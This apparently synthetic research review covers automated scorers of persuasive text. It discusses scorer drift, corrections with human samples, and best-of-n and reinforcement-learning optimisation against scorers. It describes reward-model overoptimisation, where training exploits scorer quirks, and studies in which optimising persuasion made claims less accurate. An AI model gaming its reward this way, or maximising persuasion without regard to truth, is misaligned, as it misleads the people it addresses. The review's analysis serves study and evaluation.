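The model-written texts in Pauli and colleagues' training data date from April 2024. The scorer has stayed the same since, although the models it ranks have changed a great deal. Of the fifteen models in the 2026 comparison, only Mistral-7B was also in the 2024 benchmark.

A scorer drifts when its errors change as the texts or the readers change. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, give a useful way to describe this, although they study LLM judges of chatbot answers. They write the probability that a judge prefers text i to text j as

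P(judge prefers i to j) = σ[c(θᵢ − θⱼ) + h(xᵢ, xⱼ)]

Here θᵢ and θⱼ are the scores the two models would get from people's choices, and σ turns the total into a probability. The number c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about. The function h is the judge's bias, which depends on text features such as length and formatting.

Their method learns c and h from older models that both people and the judge have compared, then estimates a new model's human score from the judge's choices alone. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, its estimates had smaller errors than those of competing methods. But it works only if c and h stay the same and the new texts resemble those in the old comparisons. A persuasion scorer that ranks new models without a human check relies on similar assumptions.

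If c falls, the scorer's ratings will differ less between new models than people's ratings do. If h changes, the scorer will consistently rate some models too high relative to others. Reliability could stay at 0.99 in either case. In 2024, words such as "truly" and "shocking" were typical of the more persuasive versions. Suppose a 2026 model strengthens a charity appeal with one concrete detail about one child and no loaded words. Readers might find its version much stronger while the scorer gives it an average mark. Strong new models could also bunch together near the top of the scale, since the scorer already underestimated large gaps in 2024.

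Nobody seems to have tested a persuasion scorer for drift, but the test would be simple:

1. Choose new source texts, and have models from both 2024 and 2026 rewrite them. LLaMA3 and Mixtral have open weights, so researchers can still run them.
2. Mix the rewrites together without naming the models, and have new raters compare each one with its original.
3. Subtract the scorer's prediction from the average rating of each rewrite. If these errors are larger for the 2026 models, or point in a different direction, the scorer hasn't kept up with the texts.
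4. Have the same raters judge some of the original 2024 pairs. If their answers differ from the old ones by more than ordinary disagreement would explain, readers' tastes have changed or the new panel is different.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 rewrites from each period would usually be enough to detect a shift of about 0.4 points on the scale from −3 to 3.

### Correcting the ranking with a small human sample

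Human ratings of a few texts per model can also correct the ranking. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for any field where predictions are cheap and measurements are expensive. For each language model,

corrected mean = mean score on the unrated texts + mean of (human rating − score) on the rated texts

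The second term estimates how far the scorer is off for that model. Suppose two models each write 1,100 texts, and people rate a random 100 from each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer's mean on the 1,000 unrated texts | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Scorer's mean on the 100 rated texts | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| People's mean on the same 100 texts | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Correction | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Corrected mean | 0.65 | 0.69 |

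The scorer ranked model A first, but after correction model B ranks first. The scorer overrated A and slightly underrated B, and those errors together were larger than the gap between the models.

The corrected means have a margin of error too. With n rated and N unrated texts, the 95 per cent interval for one model is

corrected mean ± 1.96 × √(variance of the scorer's errors / n + variance of the scores / N)

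If the scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.15, B leads by 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.044. The reversal is therefore likely but not certain. Collecting 200 ratings per model would reduce the margin to about 0.032. The uncorrected scores put A ahead by 0.02 with a margin of only 0.013, so a researcher who tested them directly would report a significant result in the wrong direction.

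This can happen even with a judge that agrees closely with people. Arawjo (2026) simulated many such comparisons in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For ratings on a scale with a few steps, false positives were most common when the judge's agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because an accurate judge produces little noise, so even a small bias towards one model looks significant. Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen, human-rated items per model, with the same items for every model in a paired comparison. The paper also provides corrected versions of the Mann-Whitney test, which Pauli and colleagues used, and of a paired alternative.

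How much the scorer helps depends on ρ, its correlation with the human ratings. If N now stands for all the texts, rated or not, the n human ratings are worth about

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

ratings without a scorer. With 100 ratings and 1,000 texts, a correlation of 0.52, like that of IBM's model, makes them worth about 132. The 0.845 from Pauli and colleagues' cross-validation would make them worth about 280. That figure is probably too optimistic for ranking models, because their data mixed rewrites that strengthened a text with rewrites that toned it down, and telling those apart is easy. When every model is trying to be more persuasive, the correlation is likely to be lower. Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4, a correlation of about 0.63, and not to bother with the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

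The scores also need to be on roughly the same scale as the ratings. In *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) used public reward models to help estimate how often people preferred each chatbot's answers, a share between 0 and 1. With 100 human labels, the plain correction had a typical error of about 0.70, compared with about 0.04 for the labels alone. Some of the reward models gave scores on a very different scale, which made the correction term extremely noisy. Fitting a straight line from scores to human labels before applying the correction solved the problem, though the result was only slightly better than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) offers a similar remedy by giving the scores less weight when they are less informative.

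The scorer must not have been trained on the human ratings used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the correction is valid only when the predictions are independent of the human sample. Otherwise the scorer looks more accurate on the rated texts than it is on other texts, and the correction is too small. Dementaviciute and colleagues took their 230 source texts from the scorer's training data. They expected this to raise the scores but barely affect the ranking, since every model rewrote the same texts. A human sample for correction should still use texts that were not in the training data.

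The standard formula also assumes that the items to be rated are selected at random. It doesn't allow for using earlier results to choose them, for example by collecting most of the ratings for models that look close. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version that allows this.

The correction moves a ranking towards whatever the human sample measured. If people say which text uses more persuasive language, it improves the ranking of persuasive language. Researchers could measure belief change instead, but the scorer would then barely reduce the number of readers they need. If arguments differ as little and readers as much as in the earlier example, even a perfect scorer would correlate with a single reader's change of view at only about 0.20. With ρ² at 0.04, using the scorer with 400 readers would give at most the precision of about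 417 readers without it.

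## Using a scorer to select or train persuasive text

Besides ranking models by the texts they write, a scorer can improve the texts, either by picking the best of several drafts or by supplying the reward used to train a language model. Both uses need a better scorer than ranking does. A ranking averages over many texts, so many of the scorer's errors cancel out. Selection and training favour the highest-scoring texts, which may score highest only because the scorer has overrated them.

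### Picking the best of several drafts

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n candidate texts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If scores and true effects both follow bell curves, the expected gain over a random candidate is

gain = r × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between score and true effect among the candidates, and m(n) is how far the highest of n scores lies above the average. Both the gain and m(n) are in standard deviations.

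| Candidates (n) | Highest score, m(n) | Gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 |

Even a scorer with a correlation of 0.3 is useful here, because the text it picks from 12 candidates is on average 0.49 standard deviations above the mean, which is better than about 69 per cent of candidates. Each extra candidate helps less than the one before. Going from 12 to 20 means writing and scoring two thirds more texts, but increases the gain by only about 15 per cent.

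The r in this formula is usually lower than a scorer's correlation on its test set. Suppose a scorer correlates with true effects at 0.6 across arguments by many writers. Candidates that one model writes for one prompt resemble each other, so the standard deviation of their true effects might be only half that of the test set. If the scorer's errors stay the same size, r falls to about 0.35. Because both r and the spread of true effects are smaller, picking the best of 12 gains only 0.29 of the test set's standard deviation, compared with 0.98 if the candidates had been as varied as the test set.

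Pairwise accuracy, a common way to test reward models, also makes selection look easier than it is. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested 24 reward models on sets of four responses in different styles, with each prompt written so that only one response suited it. The best model in the pairwise test scored the right response above a wrong one 70 per cent of the time (chance is 50), but above all three wrong ones only 49 per cent of the time (chance is 25). No other model did noticeably better on the stricter test.

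The drop is about as large as expected. With bell-shaped scores, a model that gets 70 per cent of pairs right should rank the right response first among four about 47 per cent of the time, and first among twelve about 23 per cent. The scores also changed with the wording of the prompt. When Zhou and Li paraphrased a prompt, the same model kept all four responses in the same order across three versions only 58 per cent of the time.

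These percentages may not carry over to persuasion, because the tests concern how well a style suits a request and language models wrote all the responses. Missing the best candidate matters little if the second best is nearly as good. The expected gain is therefore a better measure of a scorer's usefulness, but calculating it requires knowing the candidates' true effects.

### When the highest scores are mistakes

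The formula assumes that the scorer is as reliable at the top of its range as elsewhere. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of candidates contain a quirk that the scorer badly overrates, such as too many emphatic words. These texts score 5 standard deviations above average, but their true effect is 1 standard deviation below average. For all other candidates, r is still 0.3.

| Candidates | Chance that at least one has the quirk | Average score of the chosen text | True gain |
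|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.34 | 0.21 |
| 12 | 22% | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 33% | 2.91 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 87% | 4.67 | −0.77 |

This is overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. An ordinary test could easily miss the problem, because the quirk only lowers the Spearman correlation across all candidates from about 0.29 to 0.24.

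The best-known demonstration is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They had a large reward model play the part of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the true gain roughly followed

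gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the text from what the model normally writes, and α and β depend on the scorer. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Picking the best of 12 drafts gives a d of 1.25, and picking the best of 1,000 gives only 2.43, so choosing among a dozen drafts is fairly gentle optimisation.

### Training a model against a scorer

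Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In one common version, the model writes several replies to the same prompt and the scorer rates them. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If four replies score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the last reply becomes more likely and the first less likely.

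Over many rounds, this can lead the model to write texts that it would almost never have produced before. Nobody rated texts like these when the scorer was built, so its errors on them are unknown. Researchers usually limit the drift with a penalty:

objective = average score − β × distance from the original model

The penalty discourages all large changes, good or bad. It can't separate real improvements from texts that the scorer overrates.

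Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, found a similar problem in persuasion. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade a larger model playing people with hidden reasons for resisting, in settings such as health care and financial advice. After each exchange, the system asked the simulated person three yes-or-no questions that the persuader could not see: whether the persuader understood their worries, whether it was persuasive, and whether they felt more open to the proposal.

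The belief score was the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions. The persuader's reward for each turn was half the change in this score. At the end, it also received 3 points for full acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision or −3 for rejection. An LLM judge of its strategy could then add or subtract up to 2 points.

The outcome depended on how much weight the belief score had:

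| Weight on the belief score | Full acceptance in 120 new scenarios |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 30.0% |

At full weight, the simulated people's final belief score was as high as at half weight, but far fewer of them accepted the proposal. Training on the belief score alone did worse still, with 19.2 per cent accepting fully and 37.5 per cent conditionally. One of the three questions is a rating of persuasiveness, so a high rating didn't guarantee acceptance even with a simulated audience.

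The gap between 52.5 and 30.0 per cent is too large for the choice of scenarios to explain. But the researchers trained only one model at each weight, and the table shows the best saved version of each, so retraining could give somewhat different figures.

### A reward model tested on people

The strongest evidence that a scorer can make text more persuasive comes from the GPT-4o reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to predict belief change. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They made training examples from the first turn of each conversation, the first two turns and so on, so that the model learned to predict the final belief change from any point in a conversation.

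They also trained it to predict whether the person had given the latest message a thumbs-up, what the person would write next, and how they would rate the conversation. They used only the predicted belief change to choose replies, and added the other tasks to keep the model from learning quirks of its training data.

In the second experiment, people talked to Llama 3.1, an open model, with either 8 billion or 405 billion parameters. The researchers randomly assigned them to an ordinary version, one in which the reward model chose among 12 candidate replies at each turn, one trained to imitate persuasive conversations, or one with both the reward model and this training.

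The reward model added 2.32 points of belief change, on a 100-point scale, to a starting effect of 7.3 points. It raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation training added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Noise may explain why imitation had so little effect. Its 9,270 training examples came from the quarter of conversations with the largest unexpected shifts in opinion. Many of these shifts probably happened because the person was easy to persuade, so the model would have learned to copy ordinary replies along with good ones. The reward model learned from both successes and failures, so chance differences between people were more likely to cancel out.

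The gains were smaller for proprietary models, which started from an average effect of 9.8 points. The reward model changed their effect by −0.08 points in the second experiment and +0.80 in the third, where it chose among 20 candidates, for a weighted average of +0.63. The second experiment had only about 2,100 people in each of these groups, so its result is imprecise and doesn't contradict the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the gain shrinks as the candidates become more alike.

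The supplement's description of how the researchers trained the reward model doesn't report the model's accuracy on new conversations. We can't infer that accuracy from the 2.32-point gain either. If the system had chosen once among 12 whole conversations, that gain would require the correlation between the model's scores and the conversations' effects, multiplied by the standard deviation of those effects, to be about 1.42 points. For example, the correlation could be 0.3 and the standard deviation 4.7 points. But conversations averaged seven turns, so much weaker selection at each turn could have added up to the same gain.

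The missing figure matters less than it would for most scorers, because the researchers measured the effect on people directly. The figure would still help show whether a better reward model or more varied candidates would increase the gain more. The researchers think their result is probably a lower bound, because all the candidates in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy. Choosing between strategies as well would give the reward model more varied candidates to select from.

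It is unknown how long the extra effect lasts. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, but this follow-up was part of the first experiment, before the reward model existed.

### Newer attempts

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of training by asking 835 Americans to report their views before and after reading texts on ten political issues. They started with a Llama model they had trained on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests. They then trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's persuasion dataset, and finally used preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse texts without a separate scorer.

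Imitation increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model, and preference optimisation added only 0.03. With about 167 people per group, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so preference optimisation could still have a modest benefit.

Imitation looks better here than in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the comparison was easier. Training on conspiracy websites may have made the model argue badly, and imitating ordinary arguments could have partly corrected that.

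The preference pairs were also very noisy. The researchers paired arguments for the same claim when one reader's view had moved at least 3 points more than another reader's. If the standard deviation is 1 point for individual changes and 0.2 points for arguments' true effects, as in the earlier example, an observed gap of 3 points implies a true gap of only about 0.12 points on average. The argument labeled the winner would be the better one in only about two thirds of pairs. A scorer trained on these pairs would have had the same problem.

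*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning for a chatbot that sells motor insurance. A small selector model decides which of four specialist models to consult. The specialists cover the customer's intentions, the customer's mood, key terms and the best persuasion strategy. Another model then writes the reply. The selector's reward combines five scores, including an LLM judge's rating of persuasiveness.

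Annotators with experience of insurance dialogues rated the replies from 1 to 5 for persuasive effectiveness. When Mistral 24B generated the replies, the average rating rose from 3.10 after ordinary fine-tuning to 4.54 with the full system. No customers took part, and the conversations followed a fixed script in which a reply could not change what the customer said next.

| Study | Source of the reward or preferences | Tested on | Result |
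|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Model trained on people's belief change | People's belief change | +2.32 points for open models, +0.63 for proprietary ones |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Pairs based on people's belief change | People's belief change | No clear gain from preference optimisation |
| Kirti and colleagues | Classifiers, text measures and an LLM judge | Annotators' ratings | 3.10 to 4.54 out of 5 |
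| Liu, Shen and colleagues | A simulated person's answers and decisions, and an LLM judge | Simulated people | 35.8% to 52.5% acceptance |

Only the first two studies measured whether people changed their minds, and only the first, which used best-of-n selection, found that optimising for a scorer helped. In these studies, the evidence for reinforcement learning comes from annotators' ratings and simulated people.

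### Judging a system with its own scorer

Selecting texts by score raises their scores almost by definition. If scores correlate with actual persuasiveness at r = 0.3, the best-scoring of 12 candidates scores 1.63 standard deviations above average but is only 0.49 standard deviations more persuasive than average. Reporting the gain in score as the gain in persuasiveness would overstate the real improvement more than threefold.

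Kirti and colleagues discuss this circularity and give two reasons why their system avoids it. The reward trains only the selector, which chooses among just 16 combinations of specialists. The model that writes the replies learns to reproduce reference answers and never trains on the reward directly. These limits are sensible, since 16 options leave little room to exploit a scorer's quirks. But an LLM judge rates persuasiveness in both the reward and the automatic evaluation, so the selector could still learn to pick whatever such judges rate highly.

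The annotators' ratings are better evidence. For Mistral 24B, they were 1.44 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, while the LLM judge's were 0.47 points higher. Overoptimisation would normally raise the judge's ratings more than the annotators'. The comparison is rough, because people and LLMs may use a five-point scale differently.

Another remedy is to evaluate with a second scorer that played no part in selection. This works only if its errors are unrelated to the first scorer's. Suppose both scorers correlate with true effects at 0.3, and the first has picked the best of 12:

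| Correlation between the two scorers | Gain according to the second scorer | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 (unrelated errors) | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 1.47 | 0.49 |

In the first row, dividing 0.15 by the second scorer's own correlation of 0.3 gives the true gain. In the last row, the second scorer makes most of the same mistakes as the first. IBM's argument scorer and the rebuilt version correlated at 0.90, so a second model trained on the same ratings may be almost useless as a check. A useful test scorer needs ratings from different people and preferably a different kind of model.

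New raters are safer, provided they compare selected texts with randomly chosen candidates from the same model without knowing which is which. Their ratings would show whether selection improved rated persuasiveness, but this is only weakly linked to belief change, which takes many more people to measure. If the standard deviation of arguments' true effects is 0.2 times the standard deviation between readers, a gain of 0.49 on the first scale is a difference of about 0.1 on the second. Detecting that difference would take about 1,700 readers each for the selected and randomly chosen texts.

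### Persuasion without truth

A reward model trained on belief change gives a false claim the same reward as a true one if both persuade people equally. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how this kind of training affected accuracy. GPT-4o picked out the factual claims in each conversation, and a version with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

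The share of accurate claims in the open models' conversations fell by 2.22 percentage points with the reward model and rose by 4.89 points with imitation training. It may have risen because the imitation data left out conversations with the weakest models, which tended to be less accurate. Using both kinds of training may avoid the loss of accuracy. If the two effects add together, the resulting system would be about 2.7 points more accurate than the ordinary version and still gain the reward model's 2.32 points of persuasion.

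The researchers also found that conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.30 points of belief change per extra claim. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect, so it was probably also selecting better claims or better ways of presenting them.

False claims themselves don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. But this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts and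 start using weaker ones.

The loss of accuracy could be larger when someone tries to make text as persuasive as possible. The researchers used a statistical model to find the most persuasive combinations of language model, prompt, training and personal information. These combinations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and 30 per cent of the claims they produced were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent across all conditions.

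An accuracy term in the score is the obvious remedy:

combined score = predicted belief change − w × number of inaccurate claims

If w is 0.5, a reply with a predicted effect of 3.0 points and two false claims scores 2.0, and ranks below an accurate reply with a predicted effect of 2.6. A simpler rule discards every candidate with a false claim and picks the best of the rest. Suppose this removes 4 of 12 candidates, independently of how persuasive they are. With r at 0.3, the expected gain falls only from 0.49 to 0.43 standard deviations.

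Either version needs an automatic fact-checker, and selection will then favour false claims that the fact-checker misses, so people should check a sample of the chosen texts. A fact-checker also can't catch an argument that misleads by leaving something out. As another kind of penalty, Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest asking the simulated person whether they feel pressured and reducing the reward if they do, but they didn't try it.

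### Whether to release a scorer

A public scorer lets other researchers repeat a study, test new language models and look for errors in the scorer. It also lets anyone select more persuasive text. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use reward models to build persuasive systems without the safeguards that proprietary systems have. They also point out that exclusive access to the best persuasion training could concentrate power in a few organisations, which is an argument for openness.

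The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones. The quote omits that fine-tuning the small Llama on persuasive conversations gave no reliable gain. The model caught up only when a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, chose its replies. That reward model ran on OpenAI's service, so someone with a laptop would have had the small model but not the reward model that made it more persuasive.

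Releasing the weights of a reward model like this would therefore give people something they can't easily make themselves. The researchers published their code and summary data but, to protect participants' privacy, withheld the conversation logs needed to retrain it. By contrast, anyone can already train a scorer on IBM's public ratings, and there is no comparable evidence that selecting text with such a scorer changes people's minds, so releasing another one would add little risk.

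AISI reports little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. It also notes that the strongest effects came from long, information-heavy conversations, which people may not choose to have outside a paid study. These findings make the danger less immediate, but they aren't good reasons to release a tool that can't be withdrawn once people have copies.

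Keeping the weights private and offering scores through a service is a possible compromise, but it isn't safe by itself, because best-of-n selection needs only the scores. Limiting requests would help. Ranking a language model on 230 texts takes 230 scores, while choosing among 12 replies at each turn of a seven-turn conversation takes 84. A monthly limit of 5,000 scores would therefore allow tests of about 20 models but cover only about 60 conversations. But researchers would again depend on a service that its owner can change or close.
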